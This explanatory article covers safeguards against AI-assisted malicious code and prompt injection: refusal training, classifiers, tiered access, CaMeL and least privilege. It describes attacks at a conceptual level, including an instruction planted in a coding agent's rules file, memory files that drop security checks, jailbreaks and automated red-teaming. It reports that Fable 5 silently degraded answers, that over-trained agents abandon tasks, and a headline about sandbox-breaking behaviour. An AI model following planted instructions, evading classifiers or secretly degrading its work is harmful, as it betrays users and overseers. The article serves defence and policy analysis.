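# Safeguards against malicious code and prompt injection in AI models, and the policy dispute over them

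## What are malicious code injection and prompt injection?

Large language models are AI systems that answer written requests with text or computer code. The companies that make the most capable ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, add safeguards, which are measures that keep people from using a model for harm. Newspapers often call them guardrails. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training that makes it refuse certain requests. Others are separate from it, such as a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

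These safeguards address two different security problems. Malicious code injection means putting harmful code into someone else's software or systems, in this case with a model's help. The attacker is the user, who asks the model for the code. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, an email or a code file, so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Here the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who may never have used the system.

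In June 2026, the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, over a reported way to bypass its safeguards.

### When the user is the attacker

Anthropic has described one such case involving its own model, Claude. A group the company suspected of working for the Chinese government used Claude in an espionage campaign against roughly 30 targets around the world and, according to a May 2026 Westword article, got into a small number of them. Anthropic says it broke up the campaign by banning the accounts, notifying the affected organisations and working with the authorities.

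Training is the basic safeguard against such users. Developers show a model thousands of requests it should not answer, as The Indian Express explained the same month, and the model learns to recognise similar ones. A user who is refused may then look for a way of prompting the model that gets past the refusal, which is called a jailbreak or bypass. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user that aims to get around restrictions on what the model will produce. Some jailbreaks unblock only one narrow task, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

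How hard it is to get past a model's safeguards depends on the model and on the attacker's patience. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The Indian Express that determined people can do it, "sometimes without significant effort". He runs a company that sells help with securing AI systems, so he has some financial interest in the question, though the article gives several examples that support his claim.

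An attacker can also avoid the need for a jailbreak by using an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and whoever holds them can train it further. NIST notes that attackers do this to remove a model's refusals. No company controls the downloaded copy, so the user has no account to ban and can switch off any classifier. A November 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, a safeguard on a closed model keeps a given capability away from a determined attacker for some months, which may be long enough to repair a good deal of software.

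A request often does not show who is asking. Defenders and attackers both routinely look for weaknesses in networks, and security specialists call such skills dual use. In spring 2026, the security firm LayerX told Anthropic about a loophole in Claude's safeguards, which was still open weeks later. The Indian Express pointed out that closing it might stop some attackers but might also stop companies from testing their own defences.

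### When the user is the victim

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it, and the model does so. The recruiter asked for nothing improper, and the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

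The trick works because a model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from all of it. According to David C, nothing inside the model marks one part as an order and another as data. Older software had a similar flaw. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers learned to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C argues that language models offer no such separation, and that developers may never be able to fix the flaw completely. They can make an attack less likely and limit the damage it does.

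NIST's definition of prompt injection is somewhat wider than the recruiter's case. It covers any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party, usually the designer of the application. NIST then divides it by who does the injecting:

- In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the designer's. A customer who gets a shop's chatbot to drop its rules and write poems has done this.
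- In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls something that the model will take in while it works, such as a document or a web page. The CV belongs here, as do the cases that worry governments and companies most, because the victim is somebody else.

Direct prompt injection and jailbreaking are easy to confuse because the user is the attacker in both. The programmer Simon Willison separates them by target. His definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of a model and jailbreaking as an attack on the model's own safety filters. Prompt injection requires joining trusted text to untrusted text, so someone who talks a bare model into writing a virus has jailbroken it but has not carried out a prompt injection. NIST distinguishes them less sharply and mentions jailbreaks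 carried out through an injection. The difference matters in practice because a developer can greatly improve a model's refusals without making the recruiter any safer.

### Where the terms came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was supposed to translate a piece of text and instead followed directions contained in it. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection. Within days of his post, people were using the technique to make a recruitment startup's Twitter bot publish absurd replies. Willison initially hoped that model makers would offer one input for instructions and another for data, but in April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with models as they were then built.

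In these early examples the attacker typed the text into the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what would happen "if it is not the user prompting", and named this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. They showed it working against Microsoft's Bing Chat and code-completion tools. They also warned that attackers could plant instructions in code that programmers import from public collections, which is the route in the example below. They date the popular use of "jailbreaking" to shortly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when users reported that they could get round its filters. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

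### A coding agent and a planted instruction

The two problems arise together in agents. An agent is a model that pursues a goal someone has given it, using tools over many steps, for example to run code or browse the web. A coding agent can read a whole project, change its files, run the tests and install other software.

Suppose a developer asks such an agent to fix a bug in a program's login page. Some weeks earlier, the developer downloaded a file of coding rules from the internet and put it in the project folder. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, 2026) lists such rule files, along with skill files and project templates, among the things developers commonly import. Somebody has planted an instruction in the downloaded file that tells the agent to add a few lines that would let an outsider in when it works on the login code.

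The first chance to stop the attack is when the file enters the project. The developer could read it, or a detection tool could scan it for text that looks like an injection. David C is wary of tools that only block known phrases, because an attacker can word the same instruction in endless ways.

Next the developer types an honest request to fix a bug, so a classifier that checks user requests has no reason to flag it.

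The agent now assembles the text that it will send to the model. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of agents at work in poisoned projects, writes this as

I₀ = P_sys ⊕ P_sr ⊕ P_user

where P_sys is the standing prompt from the agent's maker, P_sr the skills and rules in its configuration, P_user the developer's request, and ⊕ means joining one text to the next. After that the agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as opening a file, the agent carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as more text. The planted instruction can come in with the rules at the start or with a file that the agent opens later. Two safeguards apply here. The agent's maker can mark outside material as data, and the model's developer can train it to give its real instructions priority over anything in that data that looks like an order. Both lower the odds of success without building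 a wall.

If the safeguards against prompt injection fail, the model may start to write harmful code that it would refuse to give an openly malicious user. The safeguards against malicious code then apply. The model's training may lead it to refuse, or a classifier that checks answers may block the output. These safeguards work best when the code is plainly harmful. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), a study of the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of every session, describes a subtler attack. The planted file recommends leaving out certain defensive checks, as if this were the project's house style, without ever asking for a vulnerability. The resulting code could work correctly and still be open to attack. Since coding assistants sometimes write vulnerable code with no attacker involved, a reviewer could easily take the missing checks for an ordinary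 mistake.

The agent then saves the change and may run commands, and Liu stresses that it does so with the developer's own privileges. The useful safeguard here is a limit on the tools themselves, enforced by ordinary software that no wording can override. David C recommends a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent that had just read a stranger's file could then still edit a draft, but it would need the developer's approval to publish code or send data out.

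The final stage is human review and monitoring. The developer may review the agent's changes before accepting them, and the company may log what the agent read and did. David C expects that attackers will need several tries and that failed tool calls in the logs can therefore give early warning. It is less clear how much the agent's own account of its work will help the developer. One of the two research questions in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* is whether the agent's reasoning and closing message reveal the influence of a malicious file.

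The result is a malicious code injection, since a model helped write harmful code that ended up in someone else's software. It happened through a prompt injection, and the account holder was innocent. Anthropic responded to the espionage campaign by banning accounts, which in this case would punish the victim. The International AI Safety Report describes developers as moving towards "defence-in-depth", which combines safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm. Developers have reason to do this, since each safeguard in the login page example could plausibly fail.

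### Why the stakes rose in 2026

The harm either attack can do depends on the model's capabilities. Anthropic judged its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, too capable for general release, and on April 7 its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that only selected organisations would get access. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

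Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

An attacker who finds a flaw must still build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to make the software do something it should not. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, writing for Anthropic in May 2026, said in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits was one of the company's main reasons for the limited release. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into exploits and combine the pieces into a complete attack.

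These are a developer's claims about its own product, but outsiders have tested some of them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one.

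In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found stronger evidence that Claude Mythos had advanced at building exploits than at finding flaws. On about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit building, the model was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Partners reported far more vulnerabilities after they got access, but they also had up to $100 million in usage credits to spend on looking, and older models might have found many of the same ones. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program that several AI scanners had already checked, found only one low-severity flaw with Mythos. The case for caution therefore rests more on the model's ability to build exploits than on the thousands of discoveries that made headlines. On the day Anthropic announced that it would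 restrict access to the model, Willison (2026) supported the decision in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Westword reported that the White House objected when Anthropic first tried to widen access. On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations after what it called close collaboration with its partners and the US government, among others (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In April, Anthropic had said it would not release models of this class to the general public until safeguards could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model.

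## How do safeguards against malicious code work?

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a successor to the model it had held back in April. It came in two versions with the same weights. Claude Fable 5 is open to the public and has safeguards that block most offensive hacking work. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and at launch only partners in Project Glasswing could use it.

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to refuse some requests outright. Classifiers check each conversation as it happens, and when they block a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic also stores the traffic for at least 30 days and searches it for misuse. Anthropic calls this combination defence in depth in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and says it makes the model very difficult to misuse.

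### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training works even when no other software checks the conversation. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions, Mythos 5 without classifiers gave a harmless response to about 97.1% of clearly harmful requests and refused only 0.03% of acceptable requests on sensitive subjects. The requests covered 16 areas of company policy in seven languages.

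Fable 5 scored about the same on the harmful requests, at 96.9%, with its classifiers switched on. Most of the 16 areas presumably lie outside the few subjects the classifiers cover, such as hacking and biology, so refusals there depend on the model's training. A 3% failure rate matters much more if an attacker can keep asking than if an ordinary user asks once.

An attacker can also split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 often took the earlier pieces into account. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time, presenting each as a separate technical question. The model declined the later requests and cited what the earlier ones had already assembled. This behavior would also help against someone who asks for a virus one function at a time.

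However, refusal training does not remove the model's knowledge. Anthropic tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training to refuse. The company expects that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 had broadly the same dangerous capabilities as the finished model, though it did not compare the two directly. A successful jailbreak therefore gives the attacker access to skills the model already has.

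Anthropic tested how easily this happens by building an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker tried to steer other models through short hacking tasks. It had up to 400 turns, could rewind the conversation after a block, and could break a task into smaller steps. It completed most of the tasks with Opus 4.6, which has no classifiers that block hacking requests. It completed 73% with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, which both have an earlier set of cyber safeguards, and 5% with Fable 5.

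The drop to 5% is large, and the attacker had the same tools each time. But the tasks were mostly simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and the attacker was an AI system that Anthropic built. Skilled people got further with Fable 5 in outside tests.

### From Constitutional Classifiers to Fable 5

Anthropic modelled Fable 5's classifiers on an earlier design called Constitutional Classifiers. These are language models, and by May 2025 the company was using them to keep people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

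Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains the main evidence for the early design. In a public challenge, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tried to get a model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. On the first question, 339 people got past the classifiers. Only four of them got answers to all eight, and Anthropic estimates that this took each of them at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. In a separate trial, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on most of the questions.

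Even successful jailbreaks often produced worse answers than an unguarded model did. Graders scored each answer by how many useful details it contained, and the jailbroken answers scored lower on average on seven of the eight questions. On one question, they averaged 6.0, compared with 9.6 for the unguarded model. Anthropic acknowledges that this probably overstates the effect, because participants moved on to the next question as soon as they had a passing score.

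These results also came from classifiers that Anthropic never put into its products. The ones it deployed were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they may be easier to get past. A classifier running during a conversation uses computing power and delays the answer, which limits how large it can be.

Fable 5's cyber classifiers work in two stages:

1. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic. It reads the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text.
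2. If the probe flags something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a larger language model trained for the job. The conversation is blocked or allowed on the basis of both verdicts.

So the larger classifier runs on only part of the traffic. To train the system, Anthropic collected examples of harmful hacking conversations, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and added attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because it considers those the main route to widespread abuse.

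Anthropic also ran the classifiers on ExploitBench, a test in which a model builds exploits for known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns, which suggests that they often need to process some of the work before they can identify its purpose. The attempts were not disguised, so the result is little evidence of how well the classifiers would detect a careful attacker. Anthropic expects the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and to need updating after that if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

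### Which requests the classifiers block

Anthropic trains the classifiers to tell apart four categories, which it published after restoring public access to Fable 5 in July. Blocking every request about hacking would be simpler, but it would also shut out people who repair software.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; building backdoors; sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
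| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defences); developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
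| Benign | Debugging; fixing flaws that someone has already identified; working out how a piece of malware operates | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Malicious code injection falls mostly in the prohibited category, which also includes supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches victims through software they rely on. Defenders use some of the prohibited techniques too. For example, a company may try to evade its own antivirus software to test it. Anthropic still blocks requests for these techniques because it thinks they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

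High-risk work is harder to sort because whether it is legitimate depends on the consent of the system's owner, and a classifier with access only to the conversation has little way to check that.

Finding vulnerabilities falls into two of the categories. Anthropic allows much of this work because a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and argues that responsible disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers can still build exploits from public reports and patches, so Fable 5's classifiers block automatic exploit generation.

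Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw gains little if other widely available models can find it, since attackers can use one of those models while defenders lose a useful tool. If only Fable 5 can find the flaw, a jailbreak would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic is most concerned about very complex flaws that normally only top security experts can identify.

This test makes sense as a measure of harm but is hard to apply. A classifier has to act before anyone knows what the model will find, so it presumably has to rely on signs such as the difficulty of the task. What counts as low-risk also changes whenever another company releases a better model. If only Fable 5 could find a flaw in June but several models could find it by December, the same request would become low-risk.

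### The safety margin

A classifier cannot sort every request correctly, so its developer has to choose which mistakes it prefers. A classifier that blocks only obviously harmful requests will miss some well-disguised ones. Anthropic therefore sets its classifiers to also block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin.

The cost of a margin depends heavily on how rare harmful requests are. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 999,000 are harmless. The developer can choose between two settings:

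| Invented example | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless requests wrongly blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| Harmful requests as a share of all blocks | about 9% | about 2% |

The wide margin stops 40 more harmful requests but also blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 999 for each extra harmful request it stops. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a missed request could do. It would be a poor trade if the worst result were a crude virus that antivirus software already recognises, but possibly a very good one if it were a working attack on a hospital network.

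The example is simpler than real use because it treats every request as separate. A serious attack usually takes many steps, which gives the classifiers more than one chance to detect it. But the attacker can also reword a blocked request and try again.

Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than any earlier model's and accepted that this would frustrate users. It said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all of Fable 5's new classifiers, including those for biology and chemistry and those meant to stop competitors from copying the model's abilities. The average also doesn't show the large differences between users. A security engineer may see several blocks a day, while a person drafting letters may never see one.

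Soon after launch, outside evaluators found that Fable 5 refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model, and its fallback rate on ProgramBench, a test of programming ability, was 100%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes Fable 5's filters as almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. At the end of June, Anthropic responded to a bypass reported by Amazon researchers by adding a classifier that made the filters stricter for some coding and debugging work.

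A developer can reduce false alarms by narrowing the margin, but this lets more harmful requests through. It can also reduce both kinds of error by training a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic says it has improved its classifiers in this way. In early tests of Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, the classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than in Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

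The company also says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Customers can easily notice the fall in blocks, but robustness is harder to confirm from outside, because a classifier that misses more attacks looks the same to an ordinary user as one that has become more accurate.

### What happens after a block

When Fable 5's classifiers block a request in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8 instead, and the app notifies the user of the switch. Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal. The fallback also makes the safety margin less disruptive, since most people whose harmless requests are blocked still get help.

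When a request from a software developer who builds on the model is blocked, Anthropic's main programming interface by default returns an error-like response that includes the category of the refusal, and the request is not passed to another model. Developers can write their own fallback or have Anthropic's servers provide one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for these developers, warns them to plan for refusals, fallback options and new billing rules.

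Fallback reduces harm only if the second model is much less dangerous than the first. Anthropic's own tests suggest this is true for building exploits. In 250 attempts to turn known crashes in a version of Firefox into attacks, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit 88.4% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 8.8% of the time. Anthropic ran this test without the browser's process sandbox, one of its main defences, so the percentages would probably be lower against a complete browser.

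The gap was much smaller when the models only had to reproduce a known flaw in open-source software from a description of it. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of the flaws on its first try, and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%. When Opus 4.8 takes over, a defender who wants help with that kind of task therefore loses little, while an attacker who wants a finished exploit loses most of what the newer model would have added. This fits Epoch AI's finding that the April model's biggest advance was in building exploits.

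Fable 5 also has safeguards against people using it to develop rival frontier models. At launch, these reduced the quality of its answers without telling users. Critics objected that users could no longer trust the answers they were getting, and one called a model that does this "categorically misaligned". Understanding AI reported that Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and began openly sending these requests to Opus 4.8.

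An open switch also has a drawback, because attackers who test different wordings can see exactly which requests the classifiers caught. Silent degradation would hide this from them, but it would also leave honest users with worse answers and no explanation.

### Searching stored traffic for misuse

Some misuse can't be detected from any single conversation. An attacker might use one session to map a network, another to study a flaw and a third to write part of the code. To spot this pattern, Anthropic needs to keep the conversations for a while and compare them.

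The company requires all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be kept for at least 30 days, including traffic that passes through other companies' cloud services. At launch, it promised not to train new models on this data, to log each time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Exceptions include data that is part of a safety investigation or that the law requires the company to keep.

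Classifiers that search stored data can be more accurate than those that act during a conversation, because nobody is waiting for their results and they can use more computing power. They cannot undo a harmful answer that the user has already received, but they can help the company identify the account and the jailbreak used, and retrain the other safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that adjusting a classifier often takes between 1 and 10 days, while a flaw that calls for a new kind of defence may take weeks or months to fix.

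The company also looks for jailbreaks outside its own records. In 2025 it paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks related to weapons, and it hired firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks for sale. After the June suspension, it opened a similar reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

Data retention is a drawback for customers with secrets to protect. Some evaluators in *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* withheld their private test questions because of retention. Hospitals, banks and law firms may have legal duties that make it difficult to leave data with a supplier.

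Anthropic has since given eligible customers a temporary option to use the Fable models with no retention for their own internal applications, according to *Covered Models*, its page listing the models under this policy. It plans to replace this option with a system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, with the first phase scheduled for autumn 2026. Until then, the live classifiers still run for eligible customers who choose zero retention, but Anthropic is much less likely to spot an attack spread over many requests.

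### Different versions for different users

Classifiers work poorly for high-risk dual use because they cannot identify the user. Tiered access addresses this by checking users beforehand. In 2025, Anthropic was already letting some organisations use its models without the weapons classifiers. Its staff vetted each organisation by hand, checking whether it was legitimate and followed Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its information.

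Mythos 5 applies the same idea to hacking. Project Glasswing partners get the model without the cyber safeguards that Fable 5 has, so they can ask it to find complex flaws or build an exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The tiers are specific to a subject. For biology researchers, Anthropic planned a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cyber safeguards still in place, so a vaccine laboratory would get no more help with hacking than the public does.

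At launch, Anthropic pointed security professionals outside Glasswing to a lesser option, Opus 4.8, which they could use for dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program, which approves such users. By November the company had expanded the programme, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) invites organisations to apply through it for access to Mythos itself.

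Business customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can now also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether they have been fixed. Help Net Security reported this with the November release. The product allows a narrower range of uses than direct access to the model, so Anthropic can rely less on knowing who the customers are.

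OpenAI similarly assigns its models to cyber capability levels and limits access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra.

Tiered access shifts some of the risk from the wording of requests to the security of accounts. An attacker who steals a vetted partner's login or access key gets the less restricted model without needing a jailbreak. Anthropic's 2025 report lists abuse of trusted users' exemptions among the ways around its safeguards, though the company considered it unlikely. It had hired outside firms to look for leaked access keys, especially markets selling exempt organisations' keys.

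## How do defences against prompt injection work?

Defences against prompt injection have to work on the material the model reads, or on what the model can do after reading it. Vetting accounts and checking users' requests do little, because the user is honest.

### Why the SQL fix does not carry over

Programmers protect databases from SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and the database interprets the command before the gap is filled. The program then sends the name that a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a command instead, the database searches for a customer with that name and finds nobody.

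A language model's prompt has no strict separation between instructions and data, and any token in it can affect what the model predicts next. Developers insert markers to show where the user's message ends and a web page begins, but the markers are tokens too. The model learns in training to treat the text after them differently, but this isn't guaranteed. A database can handle untrusted text without interpreting it, but a model has to interpret a CV to score it. A sentence about the candidate's experience goes through the same computation as an instruction to approve the candidate.

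For this reason, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks developers should stop treating prompt injection as a form of code injection. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. For example, an email assistant can read its owner's whole mailbox. A stranger can't, but can try to exploit the assistant's access by sending an email that it will read. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks they can't be fixed in this way.

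David C argues that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other precautions. His argument rests on how current models work, and he says only that there is a "good chance" prompt injection will never have a complete fix. OpenAI also acknowledged in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

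He also worries that companies are adding language models to software as quickly as they once connected websites to databases. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on databases and few had protected them.

### Training the model to rank what it reads

A developer can train a model to give text more or less authority depending on its source. The application designer's instructions rank highest and the user's come next. Text from third parties, such as web pages and tool results, should have no authority of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy. If a product review contains an order, the model should treat the order as part of the review.

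Defending against prompt injection is difficult because users often want a model to act on third-party text. A user may ask an agent to follow the steps in a repair manual or fix the problem described in a bug report. The model then has to follow the document's instructions, but only as far as the user intended. A model that ignored all instructions in documents would resist injections well but could not do these tasks.

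Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack the model during training and reward it for resisting. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In the company's own tests, 0.21% of indirect prompt injections succeeded against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also supplied the attacks for these tests, so the results are weaker evidence about attackers who use other methods.

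Training a model on more attacks does not always protect it better. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology compared two automated attack tools on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11 of 40.

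The test covered only forty tasks, and the researchers had chosen ones on which simple attacks already worked. But training on the larger collection of attacks also produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried. They attribute this to the tools often rewording a few successful attacks, which gives the model thousands of examples of the same weakness. A developer's claim to have trained a model on thousands of attacks therefore means little without some measure of how different those attacks were.

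Training can also make an agent too cautious. Help Net Security explains that after standard training, an agent may abandon a task as soon as something in the data seems wrong, which stops the attack but leaves the user's work undone. The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, instead trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of tasks when no attack was present, up from 61.86%.

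### Screening web pages and tool results

A classifier can check outside material before the model acts on it. In many of its products, Anthropic runs prompt injection probes that inspect tool results and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Microsoft combines a classifier called Prompt Shields with spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking takes little compute and discards nothing, but it depends on the model treating the marked text as untrusted.

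A classifier that discards everything it flags can block an attack but also keep the agent from finishing the user's task. Help Net Security reported that in one test on Qwen3-4B, the detection tool PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time. PromptGuard had discarded emails and documents containing information the agent needed.

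Some Anthropic products also have an auto mode, which pairs the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get a planted instruction past the probes and the resulting action past the second classifier. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently, which is plausible because they check different things, but both are trained systems and can make mistakes.

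### Designs in which untrusted text cannot choose actions

A developer can build a system so that the model reading planted instructions has no power to act, instead of trying to make the model resist them. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), published in 2025 by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, was one of the first major designs of this kind. It builds on Willison's proposal to split the work between two models.

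Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest invoice and email the amount due to the accountant. CaMeL would handle the request roughly as follows:

1. A planning model receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program with three steps: find the invoice, extract the amount and email it to the accountant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
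3. To extract the amount, the interpreter passes the invoice to a second, quarantined model, which can return a value but cannot use tools.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

An instruction hidden in the invoice reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot add a step to the program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that splitting the models is not enough by itself. If the user asks the assistant to send the amount to the address on the invoice, an attacker could change the address without changing the plan. The tag shows that the address came from an outsider, so the policy can deny the call.

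Microsoft's FIDES also controls how information moves through an agent. PYMNTS describes it as a deterministic defence, meaning it applies fixed rules rather than relying on a model's judgement.

The guarantee covers only what the policies cover. It would do little for the recruiter with the doctored CV, because the CV could still cause the quarantined model to return a high score, and the system would record that score without breaking any rule. A fixed plan also works poorly for open-ended jobs such as "read this email and do what it asks", where the next step depends on the content. And someone has to write policies strict enough to stop attacks without blocking useful work.

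*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a more technical weakness in CaMeL's plans, which use a restricted version of the programming language Python. Some features of this version make a plan hard to analyse before running it, which prevents strong guarantees about where information will go.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how CaMeL protects systems with several agents. When one agent reads a poisoned database and reports to another, CaMeL treats the report as untrusted data, so an instruction planted in the database cannot change what the second agent does. This protection presumably also makes it harder for one agent to give another a legitimate instruction that depends on what it has read.

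### Limiting the agent's powers

A developer can also give an agent fewer powers from the start, a practice called least privilege. David C advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the model can do anything its tools allow. An agent that summarises web pages does not need to send money, and if it cannot, no web page can make it do so. Anthropic considers it especially dangerous to combine access to private data with the ability to act for the user, since an attacker can use that ability to send out the data. Splitting those powers between two agents would remove much of the danger, though the user would lose the convenience of a single assistant.

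A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and network connections the agent's software can reach. It works regardless of how an attacker words an instruction, but it cannot check whether a permitted action makes sense. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example that if a sandbox allows email, an attacker could still send out confidential data in an ordinary-looking message.

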